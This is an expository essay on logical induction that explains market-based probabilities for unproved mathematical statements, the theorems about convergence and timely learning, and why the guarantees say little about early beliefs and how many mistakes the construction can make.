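# How good are early beliefs in logical induction, and can they anticipate later updates?

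## Reasoners that run out of time, and beliefs as market prices

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for revising those probabilities as the reasoner thinks longer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, and call the reasoner good if no trader working within a modest time limit can keep making money from those prices forever.

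Because the standard is about what happens "for ever", a reasoner can meet it and still be badly wrong for a very long time. This is acceptable to someone who only cares where the beliefs end up, but it is more of a problem for someone who has to use them on a particular day. Some decision theories also let an agent's early beliefs govern what it does long afterwards. So it matters how good the early beliefs are, and how far they can anticipate what the reasoner will think later.

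### A digit that nobody has worked out

A person who knows the definition of π has all the facts she needs to work out whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is even, but she may have no idea until she does the calculation. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it with uncertainty about a coin toss that one didn't see, which no amount of thinking can resolve.

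A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit in a moment, so the example only works for a reasoner who hasn't run the program. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses the 10^100th digit, which nobody has the resources to compute. He gives each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit isn't random. Mathematicians often hold beliefs like this. Before trying any divisors, they can reasonably assign a probability of about 1/ln N to a large number N being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

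Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is even". The natural probability to give φ is one half, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow it. Suppose the digit is in fact even. Then φ is a theorem, and since a theorem follows from anything, "1+1=2" implies φ. The laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so φ must be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which has probability 1. If the digit is odd, the same argument gives the negation of φ probability 1, so φ has probability 0. A reasoner whose probabilities obey these laws (a *coherent* reasoner) must therefore assign φ either 1 or 0. As Yuan explains, she can be unsure about sentences that her axioms neither prove nor refute, but she has to know every digit of π.

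The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who took up Savage's problem, called it entirely general, since it arises wherever one thing follows logically from another.

One repair is to enforce Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after somebody has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues cite similar proposals by Hacking and Paul Christiano, but point out that this repair doesn't determine which probabilities the reasoner should assign before the proof arrives, which is when she wants them.

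### Beliefs as prices

The classical defence of the laws of probability, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses her money however things turn out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that, to run a Dutch book of this kind, the bookie only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so anyone who has looked up the digit can do it. Logical induction therefore weakens the requirement to avoid Dutch books in two ways. The bookie has to work within a time limit, and a win of limited size doesn't count against the reasoner.

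A *deductive process* supplies the proved sentences. It is a computable sequence of finite lists D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each of which contains everything in the one before. Each step in the sequence is called a "day", and the reasoner may get more computing time on later days. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. If the shortest proof of φ had two million characters, φ would join the list on day 2,000,000.

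Each day the reasoner posts prices for sentences. The *price* P_n(φ) is a rational number between 0 and 1, the cost in dollars on day n of a share that pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. It is also the probability that the reasoner gives φ that day. A *market* is a computable sequence of such pricings, P_1, P_2 and so on. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, the reasoner lists only finitely many prices a day, and every unlisted sentence has price 0. A price of 0 can therefore mean either that the reasoner disbelieves the sentence or that it has not considered it yet. In the second case the negation may be unlisted too, and then the two prices add up to 0 when they should add up to 1.

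A *trader* is a strategy that issues an order each day to buy and sell shares at that day's prices, and the reasoner must take the other side of each trade. Buying 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and selling 2 shares of another sentence ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents, and leaves the trader holding −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. The numbers of shares may depend on every price up to and including the current day's, so an order is a formula with prices as its variables. A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can output the formula for day n in time polynomial in n.

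The formulas must be continuous in the prices, because otherwise no price would work for a sentence like "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader could buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 or above, when it is false, and profit either way. If the formulas are continuous, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can post a price close to that one.

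### What it takes to exploit a market

A trader may hold shares for a long time before any proof arrives, so the definition uses *worlds* to value them in the meantime. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is *plausible on day n* if its labels respect "and", "or" and "not" and mark everything in D_n true. Until the deductive process has listed enough to settle the digit of π, the digit is even in some plausible worlds and odd in others. Only one parity is really possible, but a reasoner short of time can't tell which.

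*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the simpler rule of paying a share's holder when a proof turns up would make prices measure whether a sentence is provable. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute would then be worth nothing, and so would its negation. Valuing shares by plausible worlds lets such a sentence keep a positive price, with the prices of the sentence and its negation summing to 1. It also rewards traders for spotting logical connections. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and that a trader spends 5 dollars on 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars.

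Now take a trader's net worth on day n, cash and shares together, as valued by each world plausible on that day. Collect these valuations over all days. The trader *exploits* the market if the collection is bounded below but not above. In symbols, with T_i for the order on day i and W for a world, the collection is

{ W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader that buys one share of it every day. By day n the trader has paid n/2 dollars for n shares. This position is worth +n/2 dollars in a world where the sentence is true and −n/2 dollars in one where it is false. From the first day t on which the sentence appears in D_t, it is false in no plausible world. The table uses t = 11, assuming that nothing on the earlier lists settles whether the sentence is true.

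| Day | Spent so far | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | −$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 11 | $5.50 | +$5.50 | +$5.50 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | +$500.00 | +$500.00 |

The worst valuation on any day is −$5, and in general the loss never exceeds 50 cents times (t − 1). The gain grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

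Both halves of the definition are needed. If the trader buys shares of a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, again at 50 cents a day, the valuations after n days range from −n/2 to +n/2. The possible gains grow without limit, but so do the possible losses, so the trader is only taking a bigger and bigger gamble.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

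The criterion allows a price to be wrong for a long time. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents for a million days and then moves to 1 dollar for good. The trader from the table finishes half a million dollars ahead, but it hasn't exploited the market, because its net worth never exceeds that amount. Similarly, even a trader with the correct digit of π built into its program can win only a limited amount from that one question if the price eventually reaches the truth, so a trader can exploit the market only if the mistakes keep coming.

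### Three meanings of "early"

How much this forgiveness matters depends on what "early belief" means, and people who discuss logical inductors can mean at least three things by it.

A belief can be early in the sense that the day number n is small. The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about such beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that you could set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true if you did this on each of the first million days. One inductor's prices on day 100 may therefore be far more sensible than another's on day 1,000,000, and any claim about day 100 has to be based on how a particular algorithm works.

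A belief can also be early for a particular sentence. If the proof about the digit of π arrives on day 2,000,000, then day 1,000,000 is early for that sentence, even though it is late by the calendar. It is even earlier for a sentence so long that it isn't on the reasoner's price list yet. Since the lists are finite, every day is early for infinitely many sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues are mostly interested in this case. They consider a series of theorems that are quick to write down but slow to prove, with proofs that take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on, and look at the price of the nth theorem on day n. Their theorems guarantee that such prices eventually become accurate well ahead of the proofs. So a belief that is early in this sense may be very good, like the 1-in-230 estimate for a large prime. But because the guarantee is only eventual, prices on early calendar days may still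 be inaccurate.

Finally, an agent often needs a probability before the search for a proof is over, so it has to rely on an early belief. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a player in a game that uses a logical inductor to estimate whether its opponent will cooperate. An *updateless* agent acts on the plan that its earlier beliefs favoured, even after it has learned more, rather than on its latest prices, as one would expect of the player. For an updateless agent, the early beliefs are those from whichever day its later self goes back to.

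Suppose that on day 100 an agent can commit to a deal about the digit of π: it will receive 3 dollars if the digit is even and pay 1 dollar if it is odd. If it gives "even" probability p and "odd" probability 1 − p, it expects to make 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 dollars, so the deal looks good whenever p is above one quarter. With p at one half, the agent commits. Millions of days later it has a proof that the digit is odd, and it must still pay the dollar. Committing was reasonable, since one half was a sensible belief on day 100. But if the price of "even" on day 100 was 0.9 or 0.1 for no good reason, later learning corrects the belief without changing the decision. And if neither "even" nor "odd" was on the price list that day, both have price 0, so the deal has an expected value of 0 and the prices give the agent no guidance.

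The deal shows why a promise about the limit may not be enough. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) raises a similar objection to probabilities that a computer can only approach in the limit, because there is no assurance at any finite step that the current number is close, or even that we can tell whether it is too high or too low. The paper doesn't dismiss all long-run guarantees. Statisticians rely on them constantly, but they also know something about how fast the error shrinks as the data come in. Whether we can know anything comparable about a logical inductor depends on the kind of early belief, and so does what an agent needs from that belief before it can sensibly act on it.

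## What the theorems promise, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a reasoner's beliefs as a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, so that the price P_n(φ) sits in row φ and column n. Almost all their theorems are about how prices behave along an endless path through this spreadsheet. The path can follow a single sentence along its row forever, or run diagonally, taking a new sentence each day. But an agent that has to make a decision on day 100 has only the columns up to day 100.

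### One sentence, watched forever

For every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) converges to a limit P_∞(φ) as n grows.

To see why, suppose the price of φ never settled, and fell below 40 cents infinitely often and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price fell below 40 cents and sell it the next time the price rose above 60. It would make more than 20 cents per round and never hold more than one share. Its net worth would never fall below −40 cents in any plausible world, and its profits would grow without limit, so it would exploit the market. No efficiently computable trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the swings must stop. (This trader switches abruptly between buying and selling, and the definition of a trader doesn't allow that. The full proof uses a trader that phases its orders in gradually.)

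The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Theorems get 1, sentences that the axioms refute get 0, and if φ and ψ provably can't both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their separate prices. The price of a theorem can't settle at 95 cents, for example, because a trader could then wait for the proof and buy one share a day, each at a sure profit of about 5 cents.

A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Here the trader starts with a dollar. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect more and more shares without ever spending more than its dollar, and in some plausible world each share would be worth a dollar.

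Guarantees about the limit don't help much if you need a belief soon. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a much cruder reasoner also gets every theorem right in the limit. It assigns every sentence probability 0, searches through all possible proofs, and raises a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof of it, so it never anticipates anything. Similarly, a reasoner could be coherent in the limit and still be certain, until it runs a program, both that the program will output 0 and that it will output 1.

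### A new sentence every day

The more interesting theorems are about the diagonal, P_n(φ_n). Suppose φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... are theorems and some program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. Then, by *provability induction*, P_n(φ_n) goes to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the sentences are all refutable instead, P_n(φ_n) goes to 0.

The standard example is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all its inputs. For each input n, the claim "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" can be proved by running the program. Suppose the run on input n finishes on day f(n). However fast f grows, a logical inductor learns to assign the nth claim a probability near 1 by day n, which is f(n) − n days before the run finishes.

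The trader behind this theorem would exploit the market if P_n(φ_n) fell below 90 cents infinitely often. It waits for a day a on which P_a(φ_a) is below 90 cents and buys one share of φ_a. It holds the share until day f(a), when φ_a has been proved and the share is worth a dollar in every plausible world. Then it waits for the next such day and repeats the trade. It never has more than 90 cents at stake and makes at least 10 cents each time, so its profits would grow without limit.

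This trader may profit very slowly. In the earlier example, where the proofs arrive on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, a trader that buys φ_3 on day 3 collects its dollar on day 100. If it then buys φ_100, it waits until day 10^99 to make its next ten cents. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could profit sooner, but the proof only requires the total to grow without limit.

*Logical Induction* compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had checked enough of them, he could reasonably start to trust the new ones, including those whose proofs were far beyond him. The inductor's confidence in φ_n is likewise based on the record of earlier sentences in the sequence.

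The inductor also learns relationships between sentences early. It may be unable to tell whether the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but it learns to give those three claims probabilities on day n that add up to nearly 1. So it doesn't stay certain of two incompatible outputs until the program stops, as a reasoner that is coherent only in the limit might.

### Sequences that look random

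Often the truth about φ_n follows no pattern that anyone can compute in time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. A logical inductor is supposed to give this a probability of about 10%. The example is usually stated with the nth digit, but a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could know the answer on day n, and the probability would have to go to 0 or 1 accordingly. The digits need to be much further out. On the usual definition, Ack(n,n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and the next value is far too long to write out. The sentence about the digit is still short because it only has to name the function.

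A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the share of true sentences tends to p, both in the whole sequence and in any infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select, even using the market's prices. For such a sequence, P_n(φ_n) tends to p. If p is 10% and the price stayed well below that on infinitely many days, an efficient rule could select those days by price, so 10% of their sentences would still be true and a trader could profit by buying them. Nobody has proved that the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom, so the 10% result for those digits assumes that they are.

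The 10% is also temporary. Each claim about a digit is true or false, so its probability converges to 0 or 1. A row of the spreadsheet can therefore have a different limit from the diagonal through it, and the diagonal gives the probability a sensible person would use before doing the calculation.

Other theorems concern a logical inductor's track record. One of them, *calibration*, applies when the price P_n(φ_n) is close to, say, 80% on infinitely many days. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues show why the theorem has to assume convergence, using sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But the newest complete cluster always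 contains about nine tenths of the sentences so far, so the share of true ones keeps swinging between about 90% or more and 10% or less. The reasoner's record therefore looks terrible on most days, even though 50% was the right price. Here the theorem only guarantees that the share keeps returning close to the stated probability.

Calibration is a fairly weak property, since a reasoner can cheat by saying 80% about some things it is sure of, to bring up the average. *Unbiasedness* rules out more of this. It applies to any infinite set of predictions that an efficient rule could pick out using the market's prices. If the average gap between price and truth over that set converges, it converges to 0. It is certain to converge if the predictions are sparse enough for a polynomial-time program to work out each answer before the next prediction is due.

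### Learning ahead of time, and not forgetting

If a logical inductor is going to raise its price for φ_n eventually, will it have done so by day n? *Preemptive learning* gives a partial answer. For each n, take the highest price that φ_n ever has from day n onwards. If this highest price is at least 0.9 for all large n, then P_n(φ_n) eventually stays above any level short of 0.9. In symbols,

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf sup_{m ≥ n} P_m(φ_n),

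where both lower limits are taken as n goes to infinity. A similar equation holds for the lowest later price. If the diagonal price kept falling short, a trader could buy φ_n on day n and sell it once the price had risen.

The theorem depends on a price level that every late sentence in the sequence eventually reaches. In a sequence of claims that particular remote digits of π are even, the prices of half the claims will eventually rise to 1, but this doesn't push the diagonal price up to 1, because the prices of the false claims never reach 1. Preemptive learning brings forward the conclusions that the whole sequence shares, but not the results of individual calculations.

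*Persistence of knowledge* covers the days after n. If the limiting prices of the sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern p_1, p_2 and so on, then the largest gap between p_n and the price of φ_n from day n onward goes to 0 as n grows. In the slow program's case, every p_n is 1, so for large enough n, the inductor prices the nth claim near 1 on day n and keeps it there. For the remote digits of π, the limiting prices are an unpredictable string of zeros and ones, so this theorem doesn't apply.

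### The missing date

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor assigns probabilities p_n to sentences φ_n "in a timely manner" if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that |P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for all n > N. "Timely" here means early relative to the proof. The definition sets no limit on the size of N, which can depend on ε, the sequence and the particular inductor.

Suppose that for the slow program, with ε equal to 0.1, N is 10^20. After that day the inductor is reliably right about claims whose proofs may be very far off. But on day one million it may still be badly wrong about a claim that will be proved the next day. An observer can't tell from the theorem whether N has passed. Even a long run of good prices doesn't settle this, since the theorem allows the price to go wrong again at any time before N. The results on calibration and unbiasedness guarantee even less about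 early beliefs, because they concern averages over an endless record, in which the effect of a billion bad forecasts at the start eventually becomes negligible.

The logical induction criterion does not imply any upper limit on N, however large. This follows from *closure under finite perturbations*, the theorem behind the earlier example of setting all prices to 0 on the 23rd day. If two markets P and P′ have P_n = P′_n for all but finitely many n, then P is a logical inductor if and only if P′ is.

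The proof is simple when each day's price list is finite, as it is in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. Suppose a market's prices are changed on finitely many days, and some trader exploits the changed market. A second trader can do nothing on those days and place the first trader's orders on all other days, with the changed prices written into its program as constants. The two traders' holdings differ only by the first one's trades on the changed days, so their net worths never differ by more than some fixed sum. The second trader therefore exploits the original market. No trader can do this if the original market is a logical inductor, so the changed market must be a logical inductor too.

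You can rewrite a logical inductor's beliefs on any finite set of days in this way, so no statement of the form "every logical inductor prices φ_n above 0.9 from day one million on" can be true. Setting all of an inductor's prices to 0 up to day two million gives a counterexample. For a given sequence and ε, each inductor has some N, but no single N works for all of them.

You can set prices arbitrarily on only finitely many days. If you set all prices to 0 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and every later power of ten, a trader could exploit the market by buying "1+1=2" for nothing on each of those days.

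### Sentences far ahead of the day

The theorems about P_n(φ_n) concern the diagonal, where the day number matches the sentence's index, and this pairing is somewhat arbitrary. On day 100 they concern φ_100, but an agent may well care about φ_10,000 or a sentence much further down the list.

Provability induction also applies to theorems later in the sequence than φ_n. If a program can write φ_n in time polynomial in n, another can write φ_{2n}, φ_{n²} or φ_{10n³+3} in time polynomial in n, so the price of each of these on day n also goes to 1. On day 1,000, these are theorems number 2,000, 1,000,000 and 10,000,000,003. But each of these sequences has its own N, and day 1,000 may come before all of them.

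Beyond polynomial distances, the answer depends on how long the sentence takes to write down. The table assumes that all the φ_m are theorems.

| Price | What happens to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P_n(φ_5), as n grows | goes to 1 | the limit is coherent, and φ_5 is a theorem |
| P_n(φ_n), as n grows | goes to 1 | provability induction |
| P_n(φ_{n²}), as n grows | goes to 1 | provability induction for φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, … |
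| P_n(φ_{2^n}), as n grows | goes to 1 if a program can write φ_{2^n} in time polynomial in n | provability induction for φ_2, φ_4, φ_8, … |
| P_100(φ_m), as m grows | goes to 0 if the price list on day 100 is finite | unlisted sentences have price 0 |

The condition in the fourth row is often met. "The program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input 2^n" is a short sentence even when 2^n is enormous, and the Ackermann digits are a more extreme example. So the theorems can apply to very distant questions, as long as you fix in advance which question goes with which day. This is a much weaker guarantee than sensible prices on day n for the sentences about every input up to 2^n.

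In the last row, the day stays fixed while the questions get more remote. The price goes to 0, but the correct value is 1 because every φ_m is a theorem.

The theorems are also hard to apply to a particular question, such as whether a program outputs 17 on input 32. The sentence "the program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to many sequences, including "the program outputs 17 on input n" and "the program outputs n on input 32". Garrabrant and colleagues use such sequences to argue that the sentence's probability will eventually fit the probabilities of the other sentences in them. But each sequence has its own N, and the theorems don't show whether the question comes after N in any of them.

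### The limit fails the test

A reasoner that posted the limiting prices P_∞ every day would fail the logical induction criterion, even though P_∞ gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, and obeys the laws of probability everywhere else. The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* gives the argument, which applies to any prices that never change.

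The argument needs a tree of sentences, such as "the first m bits of a certain infinite string are 0110…". Level m of the tree has 2^m sentences, one for each string of m bits. The deductive process must establish that exactly one sentence on each level is true, without ever settling which. The incompleteness theorem supplies such trees for theories like Peano arithmetic. (The post builds its tree from claims that various theories are consistent. A reader pointed out that some of these claims imply others, so that some branches are impossible, and suggested using sentences that refer to themselves instead.)

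If the constant prices on some level don't add up to 1, a trader can make a sure profit from the mismatch every day. If they do add up to 1, a second trader goes through the tree one sentence a day, selling whatever it holds and buying a dollar's worth of the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back when it sells, so it can never be more than a dollar down.

On level 10 there are 1,024 sentences whose prices add up to 1, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, and the trader is up at least 1,023 dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true. On level 20 the gain is over a million dollars. Gains of unlimited size can also occur in a single world. If you start at the top of the tree and always follow the cheaper branch, the price at least halves at every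 level, so the trader's profit on its best days has no upper limit for the resulting infinite string. The trader therefore exploits the market.

The trader succeeds against P_∞ because the prices never change. Against a real logical inductor, it couldn't count on selling tomorrow at today's price. P_∞ was never a candidate anyway, because a market's prices must by definition be computable and those of P_∞ are not, but the trader's success doesn't depend on this.

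The result looks odd because the trader isn't exploiting any obvious mistake. If we treat the constant prices as probabilities, a dollar spent on a sentence priced at 1/1,024 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of gaining 1,023 dollars and is otherwise lost, which is a fair bet. Even in the lucky world, the trader is a dollar down on most days and only occasionally far ahead. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strict and suggests two ways to relax it. We could count a trader's gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability, or we could require its net worth to tend to infinity, so that occasional spikes don't count.

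The same reader who corrected the tree sketched an argument that constant prices would still fail with the second change. A trader looks for a sequence of sentences in which the conjunction of the first n has a price of at most 2^−n. For each n, it spends 2^−n dollars on that conjunction, so it spends at most a dollar in total. If all the sentences are true, each purchase is eventually worth at least a dollar, and the gains accumulate permanently.

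One can also reply that nothing is wrong, because the criterion tests a process over time and P_∞ is a single state. A trader's net worth depends on the whole history of prices, including how they respond to what traders try to do, and a state repeated forever doesn't respond to anything. This seems right, and the finite perturbations theorem supports it, since it allows a logical inductor to have entirely absurd beliefs on any one day. A state that is perfect on every provable sentence still fails the criterion if it is repeated every day. This does mean that being a logical inductor isn't a property of one day's beliefs, so someone who wants to know whether the prices on day 100 are good enough to choose a policy with will need some other standard.

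## How many mistakes the algorithm can make before it learns

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on finitely many days, so any limit on early errors has to come from a particular algorithm. With the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, no trader can ever win more than a certain sum, which depends on the trader's place in a list inside the algorithm. This limits how many mistakes a trader can profit from, but not how long the mistakes can go on.

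Each day the algorithm merges many traders' orders into one large order and posts prices at which that order can gain almost nothing. Three subroutines do this. A *budgeter* limits each trader's losses, a *trading firm* adds up the orders, and a *market maker* finds the prices.

### Prices that leave almost nothing to gain

The market maker receives the day's combined order as a formula whose variables are the day's prices. One way to adjust any list of prices is to raise each sentence's price by the number of shares the order would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number the order would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. This adjustment is continuous because the formula is, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the order can only buy sentences that cost a dollar and sell sentences that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit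 in any world.

Brouwer's theorem shows that such prices exist but doesn't show how to find them, and they may be irrational numbers. The market maker therefore tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the order gains at most 2^−n dollars in every world, where n is the day. The gains are then at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and a dollar in total over all days.

Suppose two traders trade shares of φ. At price p, the first orders 10 × (0.9 − p) shares and the second orders 10 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. The first trader's order has weight 1/4 and the second's has weight 1/8. At 70 cents, the weighted average of 90 and 30, the first trader buys 2 shares and the second sells 4, so the weighted orders cancel. If φ turns out to be true, the first gains 60 cents and the second loses $1.20, which is 15 cents each after weighting.

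### A budget for every trader

The example also shows why traders need budgets. Without a limit on losses, the combined order could break even while one trader exploited the market and another went endlessly into debt, because the first trader's gains would cancel the second's losses.

The budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down any order that could push the trader's net worth below −b in a world that is still plausible. Suppose the budget is 1 dollar and the trader has bought one share of a sentence for 60 cents. It then orders two shares of another sentence at 50 cents each. If both sentences could still be false together, the trader has 40 cents left to lose, and the order puts 1 dollar at risk. The budgeter multiplies the order by 0.4, so the trader gets 0.8 of a share. From the next day on, the budgeter blocks all the trader's orders, because the unscaled orders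 could have lost 1.60 dollars, which is more than the budget.

A useful trader may need a larger budget than that, and no one can say in advance how large. The trading firm therefore includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. It lists all the efficiently computable traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and treats a program that overruns its limit as placing no order. It ignores trader number k until day k. From then on, the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b), so the weight halves with each step down the list and with each extra dollar of budget.

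There are infinitely many copies of each trader, but on any given day all the copies with large enough budgets place the same order, so the firm can add up the orders in finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if any efficiently computable trader exploits a market, the trading firm exploits it too. The market maker sets prices so that the firm gains less than a dollar in total, which means that neither the firm nor any efficiently computable trader can exploit them.

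### A limit on winnings

The same constants give a finite bound. What follows is a derivation from their proof, not one of their theorems.

Pick a trader k and a budget b, and let G be the net worth of that copy on some day, in some world plausible on that day. The firm as a whole is up by less than 1 dollar. Every other copy may have lost its whole budget, so the weighted losses of all copies together come to at most

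(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars.

The first bracket adds up the weights for place in the list, and the second adds up budgets times their weights. Our own copy's share of the 2 dollars is b × 2^−(k+b), which we take out again. Its weighted winnings can't exceed the market maker's dollar plus what the others lost, so

2^−(k+b) × G < 1 + 2 − b × 2^−(k+b), and therefore G < 3 × 2^(k+b) − b.

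Garrabrant and colleagues also use the 2 dollars in their proof, to show that the rest of the firm can offset a successful trader's gains by no more than a fixed sum.

Now take a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2 and so on, and count it as a mistake whenever the price of φ_n on day n is below 90 cents. The trader behind provability induction, which buys one share at a time and waits for the proof, needs a budget of only 1 dollar. If it is number 10 on the list, it can win at most 3 × 2^11 − 1 = 6,143 dollars. At 10 cents or more per mistake, it can collect on at most 61,430 of them. (Its orders have to be continuous, so it might start buying at 90 cents and reach a full share at 89. Strictly speaking, the bound counts shares bought, and a price between 89 and 90 cents counts as part of a mistake.)

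| Trader's number | Budget | Most it can win | Mistakes at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $11 | 110 |
| 10 | $1 | $6,143 | 61,430 |
| 10 | $20 | about $3.2 billion | about 32 billion |
| 100 | $1 | about $7.6 × 10^30 | about 7.6 × 10^31 |

We can halve these figures for a trader that never comes near its limit. If its net worth always stays above −b, the budgeter doesn't change its orders in any copy with a budget of b or more, so all those copies win together. Their combined weight is twice that of the first, so the bound becomes 3 × 2^(k+b−1) − (b + 1), or 3,070 dollars for trader 10.

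Larger budgets matter for sentences that are only sometimes true. If half the sentences in a sequence are true and the market prices them all at 10 cents, a trader that buys them makes 40 cents a share on average, but it needs reserves for a run of false ones. With a budget of 20 dollars, a trader that is number 11 on the list can win at most 3.2 billion dollars, as the third row of the table shows. Smaller bets give a much lower limit. If the trader buys a twentieth of a share at a time, it needs only 1 dollar and can win at most 12,287 dollars, or about 246,000 dollars at the original stakes.

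Reinvesting helps even more when every sentence in the sequence is a theorem. Suppose trader 11 starts by betting 99 cents and puts its whole balance into each new mistake. Each round multiplies the balance by at least 10/9, because a share bought for 90 cents or less pays a dollar. After 89 rounds the trader would have more than 11,000 dollars, and one more round would take its winnings past the limit of 12,287 dollars. So the market can make at most 89 mistakes that this trader bets on. If a trader buys only one share at a time, the limit on its winnings still allows tens of thousands of mistakes.

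### Mistakes nobody can afford to bet on

We can't tell from these figures when the algorithm will learn. While a trader waits for a proof, its money is tied up and it can't bet on anything else. The market can then repeat the same mistake every day without losing more money. Spreading the money more thinly doesn't help, because a dollar spent on shares at 90 cents makes 11 cents in total, however many mistakes it is spread across.

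Suppose the price of φ_n is below 90 cents every day from day 10 onwards, and trader 10 buys a new share as soon as the last one pays out. The table shows when the trader reaches its limit of 61,430 purchases, by which time the run of errors must have ended.

| When the proof of φ_n arrives | Days on which the trader buys | The run of errors must end by |
|---|---|---|
| one day later | 10, 11, 12, … | about day 61,000 |
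| 100 days later | 10, 110, 210, … | about day 6.1 million |
| on day 2n | 10, 20, 40, … | a day whose number has about 18,500 digits |
| on day 10^n | 10, 10^10, 10^(10^10), … | a tower of some 61,000 tens |

Reinvesting greatly reduces the number in the third row. The trader with 89 rounds, starting on day 11, would reach its limit around day 7 × 10^27, which is still far too late to be of any practical use.

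The trader may be even slower than this, because it must work within its own time limit. The deductive process may take a long time to produce its list for a given day, so the trader can't always tell whether its share has paid out. In the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, the trader spends at most n steps on each check on day n, and treats the share as undecided until a check finishes. It can therefore stay out of the market long after the deductive process has produced the proof that settles the share.

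Even if proofs arrive quickly, we can't say by what date the algorithm will learn, because its mistakes may be far apart. The first row of the table assumes the price is wrong every day. If it were wrong only once in a million days, and every proof arrived the next day, trader 10 would need 61 billion days to reach its limit.

These delays come partly from the market and partly from the questions themselves. Learning theorists have studied prediction with delayed feedback as a separate problem, and some of their methods have explicit error bounds.

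### What the order of the list does

The algorithm is a logical inductor whatever order it lists the traders in, since the proof only requires every efficiently computable trader to appear somewhere in the list. But the order has a very large effect on early prices.

For example, someone could start the list of traders with a million that never trade. The market maker gives a price above 0 only to sentences that the combined order mentions, so every price would be 0 for the first million days.

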